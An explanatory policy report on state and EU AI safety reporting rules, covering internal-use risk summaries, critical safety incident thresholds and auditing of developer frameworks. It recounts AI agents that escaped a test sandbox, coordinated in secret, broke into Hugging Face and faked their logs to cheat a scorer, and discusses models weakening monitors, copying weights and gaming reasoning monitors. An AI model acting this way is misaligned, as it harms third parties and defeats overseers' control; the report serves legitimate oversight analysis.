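Quarterly reporting is slow compared with the way companies use new models. Mythos Preview was internal for 42 days before its announcement. If a developer files every 91 days, and the start of such a period has no connection with the filing dates, the chance that a filing falls within it is:

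42 / 91 ≈ 46%

So in most cases, the state would receive no summary before the public knew about the model. OpenAI's entire pause could also have fallen between two filings. Delaney and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days whenever a change undermines the developer's safety case. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that such triggers depend on developers to monitor themselves, and that frequent changes might lead companies to rush the reports.

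### What happens to a summary after filing

The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that disclosure could threaten public safety, which is a fair concern for some of the contents. An account of who can reach the weights and how the company watches them would help a dishonest employee, so Delaney and colleagues recommend putting it in a separate confidential annex. They consider reporting on the model's own behaviour more suitable for a public summary.

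The Act requires less of the office in handling internal-use summaries than in handling reports of critical safety incidents. The office must review the incident reports that developers submit and publish anonymised information about them every year. State officials may also send the reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. None of these provisions mentions the internal-use summaries, so the Act's text apparently does not require the office to read them.

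Developers have had little guidance on what to include in their summaries of risk from internal use. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the secure portal through which the Office of Emergency Services receives both these summaries and incident reports. The Act lists four items for incident reports, including whether the incident involved internal use. For summaries, the page repeats the Act's sentence about the schedule but does not describe what they should contain. A developer might therefore comply with one sentence: "We assessed our internal use and found the catastrophic risk to be low."

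### New York, Illinois and the EU Code

New York's provisions are substantially identical to California's, and the summaries are confidential there too.

Illinois may give the state more control over the reporting schedule than California does. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill requires the developer to communicate its chosen schedule to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the Attorney General, "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". If "agreed upon" applies to the schedule, the agency can refuse a plan to report once a year. If it applies only to the updates, the developer has as much freedom as in California.

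The Illinois framework duty starts in 2028, but the summary duty has no start date of its own. The summary provision refers to "any assessment" and doesn't mention the framework, so a developer that has already assessed its internal use for California would probably have to send Illinois a summary from 2027. The yearly audit covers the whole section of the law that contains this duty, so an auditor will have to check whether the developer sent its summaries. California has no independent party to check this.

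The EU Code requires more detail but is less clear about when it applies to internal use. It defines "use" to include the signatory's own use of the model. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe how the model has been and will be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risk. The Code also requires protection against insiders, including models that copy themselves out of the company or commit sabotage.

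The AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, so Delaney and colleagues say only that the EU rules "arguably" cover it. In METR's example framework, which follows the Code closely, the developer writes its main report before it puts a model on the market, so a model it never intends to sell might not trigger that report.

### Carrying out an internal assessment

An assessment starts with an inventory of every version of the model in use. For each version, the developer records who can run it, which tools and credentials it has, and how long it works without human direction. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer report what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. The developer needs to update the inventory often because internal models change in small steps. Minor changes to a model's tools could together create a serious new risk, even if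 none of them justified a new assessment on its own.

A developer can use the permissions in the inventory to identify risk scenarios. A model that can edit the software that monitors it might weaken the monitor and then copy the weights. If staff can use a version without refusals, an employee might use it to plan a biological attack. A careful developer would also consider the risk that an employee uses the model in a cyberattack, although the Act's definition of catastrophic risk probably excludes it.

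For each scenario, Delaney and colleagues recommend evidence on three questions:

- Means: could the model or the employee do it, and do it without anyone noticing? A good answer today may not last, because models keep improving.
- Motive: would they? For models, testers set up situations in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to break the rules, though it may recognise them as tests.
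- Opportunity: would access limits and monitoring stop them? Testers can find out by attacking those controls. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The developer should also record faults in its own processes that weaken the evidence. At least twice, Anthropic accidentally scored models on their written reasoning during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less reliable. Anthropic said it was unsure how much one of these mistakes had affected Mythos Preview.

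The conclusion then needs a standard. Delaney and colleagues propose that internal use should not pose meaningfully greater risk than AI systems and other tools that are already public. This is practical, but it lets the permitted risk rise as public systems become more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that developers may justify weak internal governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker. A fixed baseline would avoid both problems. Whatever the standard, the written conclusion should include the strongest argument against itself, as Delaney and colleagues recommend.

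Finally, someone with the authority to withdraw the model's permissions should sign the assessment before access widens. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company. One day is enough to catch crude misbehaviour, but probably not the kind OpenAI saw, which emerged when a model worked for a long time on real tasks.

### A specimen summary

The table contains a summary by an invented company, Northmere AI, for July to September 2026. It is much fuller than the Act requires. The last column lists what the agency would need in order to question each entry.

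| Subject | Northmere's entry | What the agency would need |
|---|---|---|
| Models and users | N-4 is unreleased and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. 1,150 employees use it, and 14 of them also use a version without refusals | A dated list of all versions in use, and the reason each of the 14 has access |
| Permissions | N-4 writes 60% of new code and can change the training pipeline. People review 35% of its changes there. It cannot read model weights | How Northmere chooses the 35%, and a log of who granted each permission |
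| Scenarios | N-4 weakens its monitoring; N-4 steals weights; an employee uses the version without refusals to help make a weapon | The scenarios that Northmere rejected, and why |
| Behaviour | In 600 tests with an apparently unwatched chance to break a rule, N-4 broke it 3 times (0.5%) | Records of the 3 cases, and how often N-4 recognised a test |
| Monitoring | Staff staged 250 attacks. The monitor caught 225 (90%), usually within four minutes | Details of the 25 misses, and what N-4 could do in four minutes |
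| Real events | N-4 took 7 unauthorised actions, none of which caused harm outside the company | A description of each, and the number of tasks N-4 carried out |
| Conclusion | Catastrophic risk is low. Most of what remains comes from N-4 weakening its monitoring | Northmere's definition of "low", and its best counterargument |
| Sign-off | The chief safety officer approved continued use on 9 October. One of five reviewers disagreed | The dissent, and the findings that would make Northmere withdraw access |

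The two percentages look reassuring until they are combined. If N-4 breaks a rule in 0.5% of cases and the monitor misses 10% of violations, the rate of undetected violations is:

0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 opportunities

If N-4 had 20,000 such opportunities in a quarter, Northmere could expect about 10 undetected violations. Three cases in 600 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean about 30. Most would probably be trivial. The summary leaves out the number of opportunities, so the agency can't do this calculation.

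The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses N-4's own violations as often as it missed the staged attacks. If N-4 broke rules mainly when it expected the monitor to fail, more violations would go undetected.

The agency would have to take the figures on trust. Charnock and colleagues admit that an outsider without access to the models can hardly verify such a report. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the published framework and their reports create a written record that could later expose them. That argument is stronger for public documents than for the confidential summaries, which only the state holds. A former employee or rival researcher who could recognise a wrong figure would never see it. A developer can also mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out an unfavourable test that the law doesn't require it to mention.

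### Published risk reports and outside reviews

Anthropic has shown that a company can publish much of this material. In a pilot report from summer 2025 covering both internal and external use, it argued that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report with access to unredacted drafts and other materials.

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and again gave METR an unredacted copy. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report represented its evidence clearly on the whole but needed more analysis in places. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. A reviewer who sees the full text can tell readers of the public version whether the redactions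 hide anything important.

A review can also show that a developer's risk judgement rests on weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of a different Anthropic document, the part of the company's February risk report on automated AI research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer measure its limits. METR found that Anthropic had therefore based its judgement of the model's capability, and so of the risk, mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

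Employees who work with a model every day may well assess it more accurately than a test does. But with a sample of only 16, a fifth of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed even if all 16 had given the same answer and Anthropic had picked them at random. Staff also have a stake in the result. Delaney and colleagues accept surveys as evidence, but recommend care in wording the questions and choosing respondents. They would add measurements, such as the share of real engineering tasks that the model can complete in the company's own code. A summary that reported only "low risk" would have left out the survey.

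METR has since compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its main conclusion was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. The companies took part voluntarily, so METR's access depends on their continued consent.

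This finding does not contradict Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low, because a few agents running unnoticed are far from a catastrophe. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model evading its developer's control, as it would in a rogue deployment, but only if the harm reaches a minimum size. A developer that thought its agents could escape but not cause that much harm might conclude that it had no catastrophic risk to report in its summaries, and the state would not learn that the agents could escape.

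## Deciding whether an event is a reportable critical safety incident

The state could learn from an incident report that a developer's models can escape, even if the developer's confidential summaries never mention it. Under the California Act, every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, regardless of its revenue or what it promised in its framework. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether an event qualifies, and the definition is narrower than the name suggests.

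### Four questions to ask about an event

The developer should first check which model was involved. The duty covers only its own frontier models, though the state encourages voluntary reports about smaller ones. For a frontier model, a yes to any of these questions makes the event reportable:

1. Did unauthorised access to the model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, result in death or bodily injury?
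2. Did loss of control of the model cause death or bodily injury?
3. Did a catastrophic risk materialise and cause harm?
4. Did the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring? This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if someone is hurt as a result, though one minor injury is enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. By then it might be impossible to trace the injury to the theft.

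The amount of harm required by the question about catastrophic risk is less clear. On a narrow reading, the risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. On a broader reading, a smaller harm would be enough if it came from a risk that could foreseeably have grown that large, because the definition sets no minimum for "harm" here. The narrow reading seems more natural, since a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised if nobody was hurt. But it has the odd result that a developer would have to report a model that slipped out of control and broke one technician's finger, but not an unsupervised model that destroyed $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer.

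Only the question about deception can be answered yes before anyone has suffered harm, so only it can give the state an early warning. The California Legislature's text makes an exception for evaluations, but it applies only to deception, and only when testers designed the evaluation to elicit it. A model that deceives its developer during a test of something else can still trigger a report, and so can an injury during any test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the local news site Mission Local, describes the reporting duty more narrowly, as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation".

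"Materially increased" is the hardest phrase to apply because the Act gives no baseline for the comparison. A developer could use its latest written risk assessment as the baseline and ask whether the event would have changed the assessment's conclusion or the safeguards. An outsider could then compare the assessment with the event to judge whether the developer's answer was reasonable.

### What starts each clock

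| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Act | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York Act | 72 hours | In the version first signed, learning of the incident or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Act | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
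| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an alert on 1 March shows that a model has switched off its own monitor. By 3 March, engineers have logs showing that the model hid this from them and that the danger is greater than the company had assumed. On 12 March, the company's lawyers conclude that the event is a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the report is due on 6 March because the facts known on 3 March support a reasonable belief. In California, it is due on 18 March if the company "discovered" the incident when it had the logs, or on 27 March if it did so when the lawyers reached their conclusion. Counting from the lawyers' conclusion would let a company delay its report by prolonging the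 legal review, so a careful company would count from 3 March.

The Act gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, although the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. A company that first notices an incident six months after it happened therefore still has 15 days to report it, even if its monitoring was poor.

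Even a 72-hour deadline is manageable because the first report can be brief. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer may amend the report when it learns more.

California and Illinois also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident has put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. This duty applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so the text would not clearly require a warning if terrorists had just stolen a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt. A developer should also send the ordinary report to the state, since a call to the police may not satisfy that duty.

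Incident reporting in Illinois appears to start on 1 January 2027. In the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, section 99 brings the whole Act into effect on that day, and section 15, on incident reports, sets no date of its own. A summary in the National Law Review gives 1 January 2028 instead, but developers should be ready to report from the earlier date. The agency's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2029, two years after California's.

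### The EU's wider definition

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The $900 million of destroyed equipment would count, since the EU sets no billion-dollar minimum.

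The EU Code gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The five-day category includes stolen weights, cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A developer that signed the Code would therefore have to tell the AI Office about the intelligence service's theft within five days, but might not have to tell California at all. California's definition is wider in one respect, because a model that seriously deceives its developer without causing damage or a security breach may be reportable there but not in the EU.

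### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails because it was relying on that isolation. Agents running on the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

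OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

METR investigated within limits OpenAI set and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Mission Local reports METR's finding that agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI said the agents were seeking secret information to cheat on the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than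 steal the answers.

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His statement is clearly right for three of the four questions but doubtful for the fourth.

### Would the attack have been reportable?

Press accounts describe stolen credentials and access to Hugging Face's servers, but not access to the weights of an OpenAI model. Even if the agents had copied those weights, someone would also have had to be hurt as a result.

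OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for a time, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but no account mentions an injury. A single injury would have made the attack reportable, for example if the intrusion had disabled a service that a clinic relied on and a patient had been injured as a result.

The agents' conduct also fits the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but the known damage is far below the required threshold. On the narrow reading, the attack would have been reportable only if it had caused more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in property damage. On the broader reading, the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up might be enough, but only if a loss above the threshold had been a foreseeable and material risk.

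Whether the incident qualifies as deception is much harder to decide. Faking a log is a deceptive technique in any ordinary sense, and it makes an agent harder to monitor. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether its models would deceive the company. OpenAI could argue that the agents faked the logs to improve their results, not to escape its controls. Evidence that they were hiding their activity from OpenAI's staff or monitoring software would largely defeat that argument.

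The remaining issue is whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had left their test environment, coordinated an attack on a real company and falsified records, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own test for a week. OpenAI then paused some training, which suggests it had changed its view of the danger. But the agents had a narrow aim, and breaking into one company's servers falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. The case for reporting would have been stronger if the agents had targeted a hospital network, or if OpenAI's previous assessment had ruled out this kind of coordination.

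Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published its findings. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but most cybersecurity incidents do not involve a model that falsifies its own logs. Neither official addresses deception in the remarks Mission Local quotes.

A cautious developer would have filed a report anyway, since it would have been short and exempt from the public-records law. Counting from 20 July, the report would have been due in California by 4 August. A 72-hour deadline, which no state yet had in force, would have ended on 23 July. If OpenAI learned of the faked logs only later, the deadline for reporting an incident based on deception would arguably have run from that later date. Hugging Face's staff could also have reported the attack, because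 the Act lets the public submit reports, though the office doesn't have to review them.

Anthropic's similar cases are easier to classify. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, described them at the August hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models got into real organisations' systems while apparently believing they were still in an exercise. On Guru's account, the models did not deceive Anthropic and no customer data was affected, so none of the four questions would make the cases reportable, though a state agency would surely want to know about them.

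On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for failing to report. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that he said the company had not given detailed information on dozens of others. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

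### Whether near misses and property damage should count

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because a safeguard worked or because of luck. The Act deliberately leaves out most near misses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments made in response to opponents had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

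The argument for requiring reports of incidents that injure no one is that the state needs the information before a catastrophe. The California Legislature wrote that incident reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Requiring reports only after an injury serves that purpose badly, because the same weakness in a test environment may lead to a harmless intrusion one month and a disastrous one the next. The sponsors of the three state laws called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but the only one of those laws in force did not, in the state's view, require OpenAI to report it. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and say California must make sure that the government receives enough information about them.

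Opponents of a wider definition can argue that it would add to the regulator's workload. The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that a developer submits, including trivial ones. If a sandbox blocks a model's attempt to reach the internet, the safeguard has worked, and thousands of reports of such events could make a serious one harder to find. A wider definition could also discourage monitoring, because a company that looked harder would have more to report. And the state would be collecting detailed accounts of how models defeat their controls, which attackers would want to steal.

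The number of reports the office received would depend on how the rule was worded. If developers had to report only cases where a model got into someone else's system, Anthropic's review would have produced three reports from 141,000 logs. If they had to report every blocked attempt, and one log in 200 contained such an attempt, the same review would have produced 705 reports. Bonta's 80 incidents, even if they all happened within a single year, would average about three every two weeks. The concern about flooding the office is therefore a strong argument against requiring reports of every attempt, but a weak one against requiring reports of successful intrusions.

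OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company uses the term to mean conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was injured. But the wording that Engadget quotes concerns monitoring, which doesn't help the state unless developers also have to report the incidents they find.

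The Act's whistleblower chapter already counts property damage. Under its definition, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it results in damage to or loss of property, with no minimum amount. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, not what a developer must report. If the Legislature copied the wording into the reporting rule, developers would have to report many thefts of weights that hurt nobody. They still wouldn't have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face unless it involved a model's weights, because the definition counts loss of control only when it results in injury.

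A workable amendment could require developers to report individually each case in which a model entered a third party's system without permission, someone copied weights, or a loss of control caused property damage above, say, $1 million. They would report blocked attempts only as quarterly totals, with the number of runs they monitored. The totals would be hard to compare between companies, because the company with the best monitoring might report the most blocked attempts, but the agency could still question a company whose total rose suddenly.

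Developers can commit to reporting more incidents without a change in the law. Their frameworks must already describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and could add: "We will tell the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours if one of our models enters a third party's system without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed." This commitment would be binding on a large developer in California.

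## Turning a developer's commitments into criteria that can be checked

A promise to report every intrusion within 72 hours is easy to check, because one record shows when the developer learned of the intrusion and another shows when the state received the report. Few sentences in published frameworks are as easy to check. Anyone checking whether a developer followed its framework must first turn the text into audit criteria, which are statements precise enough that evidence can show whether the developer met them.

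### Coverage, compliance and adequacy

Someone who asks whether a framework is any good may mean one of three things:

- Coverage: does it address every subject the law lists?
- Compliance: did the developer do what it wrote?
- Adequacy: would following it keep the risk acceptably low?

Whether a framework covers the required subjects, whether its promises are demanding, and whether the company keeps them are separate questions. A company could address all ten of California's subjects and keep every promise even if it had promised only one easy test per model, while another could publish an excellent framework and ignore it.

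| Law | Coverage | Compliance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois Act | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, with a yearly independent audit | No |
| EU Code | Yes | Yes, for developers that sign it | Partly: safeguards must keep risk acceptable, but the developer proposes what "acceptable" means |

California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier text of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The Act uses the word "adequacy" only where it requires the developer to describe how it reviews its own safeguards. A regulator who thinks a company's safeguards are too weak therefore has to find a broken commitment or a misleading statement.

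Finding a violation currently depends largely on luck. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### From a sentence to a criterion

Suppose a fictional company, Northmere AI, has this clause in its framework: "Before release, the safety committee will review the test results and confirm that safeguards keep catastrophic risk low. In urgent cases the chief safety officer may approve release alone." An auditor could work through it in five steps.

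1. List every commitment. Northmere's two sentences contain at least three commitments and an exception, and each needs its own line. Footnotes, definitions and any appendix that the framework relies on belong on the list too.

2. Fix the version. The auditor needs the text that was in force when the duty fell due, which may not be the one on the website today. If Northmere changed its testing rule on 1 March, a test due in February falls under the old rule, even for a model released in April.

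3. Sort the commitments into actions, judgements and outcomes. An action is something the company does, a judgement is a conclusion someone reaches, and an outcome is a state of the world that the company promises to bring about.

4. Define the evidence before looking at any. Otherwise the auditor will tend to accept whatever the company happens to have kept. The search should also start from a list that the company did not compile for the audit, such as its public releases. An auditor who starts from a folder of committee minutes will never notice the release that has none.

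5. Record the exceptions that the text allows, and require proof that the company relied on them at the time. An "urgent case" that Northmere identifies only after the auditor asks about a missing meeting should not count.

| Part of the clause | Type | Evidence | What the evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee reviews the results | Action | Minutes dated before release, with the test report attached | Whether members read the report closely |
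| It confirms that safeguards are enough | Judgement | A signed decision with reasons and any dissent | Whether the decision was right |
| Safeguards keep the risk low | Outcome | Attack tests and incident records | Dangers too rare to have appeared yet |
| The officer approves alone in urgent cases | Exception | A note written at the time, saying why the case was urgent | Whether waiting a day would have done harm |

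Some commitments will prove untestable, and the auditor should report how many. Suppose Northmere's framework contains 60 commitments, of which it met 41, broke 2, and set aside 3 under exceptions, while 14 were too vague to test. Northmere could truthfully announce that it met 95% of the commitments that applied and could be tested (41 of 43), even though the auditor confirmed compliance with only 68% of all its commitments (41 of 60).

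### Three real clauses

The following clauses come from three companies' 2025 policies, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote and grade in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The companies wrote them as voluntary policies. Google DeepMind has since moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 and OpenAI is rewriting its document, so the clauses are included here as examples of wording. An auditor would have to start from the current legal text.

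Amazon's clause is the most precise. Its evaluators will "report to Amazon senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds the Critical Capability Threshold", and the report goes to the senior vice president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This could become the criterion "For every evaluation in the period that exceeded a threshold, all three recipients received a report." An auditor could check it by comparing the evaluation log with the reports sent. The criterion keeps nearly all of the clause's meaning, but the clause sets no deadline, so a report sent a month after release would pass. An auditor who added "before release" would be creating a duty that the clause does not contain. The criterion also depends on someone having classified each result correctly, which is a matter of judgement.

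Google DeepMind's clause on safety cases says that they "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", where "necessary" works much like "appropriate". The company can't break this clause as written, because it only "may" make an update even if monitoring shows that one is necessary. A usable criterion would be that, after each monitoring review, a named person recorded whether the safety case needed an update, and the company made every update recorded as necessary. This adds two duties that Google DeepMind never accepted, to keep the record and to act on it, so an honest auditor would mark the original clause as untestable and offer the rewrite as a recommendation. An auditor could at least have tested the wording in Version 2.0, which said that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models".

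OpenAI leaves final decisions to its executives: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." This could become the criterion "For each release, a record dated before release names who made the final decision and describes the remaining risk they accepted." Checking it would catch a release that nobody senior had approved. It would miss a reckless approval, which matters most to the public, because OpenAI's clause sets no standard for the decision. The criterion also adds a requirement for a written record, which the quoted sentence doesn't mention.

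### Studies that grade frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

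The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The study graded xAI's framework of August 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. It used Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of the company's December 2025 compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. That is sensible for a study of good practice, but Anthropic's 34% therefore does not describe the document that binds the company in California.

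A small gap between two companies' scores means little. One researcher initially scored three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't measure how often two graders working separately would have agreed. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one score from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points (25 / 65). Three such changes would be enough to reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI.

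*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which deals with grading countries' rules and not companies' frameworks, recommends measuring agreement before graders discuss their differences. It suggests a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance. The simple form shows why the discount matters. Suppose two auditors each decide that Northmere met 70 of 100 commitments, and their verdicts match on 80. By chance alone they would match on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so:

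κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Agreement beyond chance was only about half of what was possible. A drafter can use the same exercise before publication by asking two colleagues to judge separately whether an imagined set of facts would breach a clause. If they disagree, the clause is too loose.

Studies also rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's index also put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch and the Institute's index count things such as published safety research, whereas SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks, and Meta's was more explicit about how a catastrophe could unfold.

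Stelling and colleagues say they assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether the process behind it was any good or whether the company carried it out. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The scores therefore help a regulator judge coverage and, more weakly, adequacy. They don't measure compliance, so a regulator would be wrong to treat a score of 34% as evidence of a violation.

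### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the California Act. Nolan (2026) gives the best public account of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model had passed preset thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but couldn't rule it out. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model classified as High, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put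 them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

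An auditor would first establish which document is legally binding. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, and in the statements Nolan quotes, OpenAI disputed what the text meant, not whether it applied. OpenAI did not publish its separate legal framework until May, and says in it that the document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Anyone making the same complaint today would first have to show that the disputed clause is part of the binding text.

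It is easier to decide which version of the framework applies. The framework as it stood on the day of release governs, even if the company clarifies how it reads the framework in a system card published that day, as OpenAI did.

That leaves two possible criteria. The Midas Project's reading gives "If OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity, the safeguards are in place before release." OpenAI's defence suggests, but does not prove, that the company would fail this criterion. OpenAI's reading adds a second condition, "and the model has long-range autonomy", so the auditor also needs evidence about autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its staff, including its Safety Advisory Group.

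The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to "take on long-running tasks" and says it made coherent progress over long horizons in hacking exercises. These statements don't refute OpenAI's position, because a model can do long tasks under a user's direction without having the independence that OpenAI meant. But OpenAI applied two different standards of proof to the same release. It took the cautious course on cyber ability because it could not rule out the High level, yet it counted autonomy as absent because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, its own reading might have required the safeguards.

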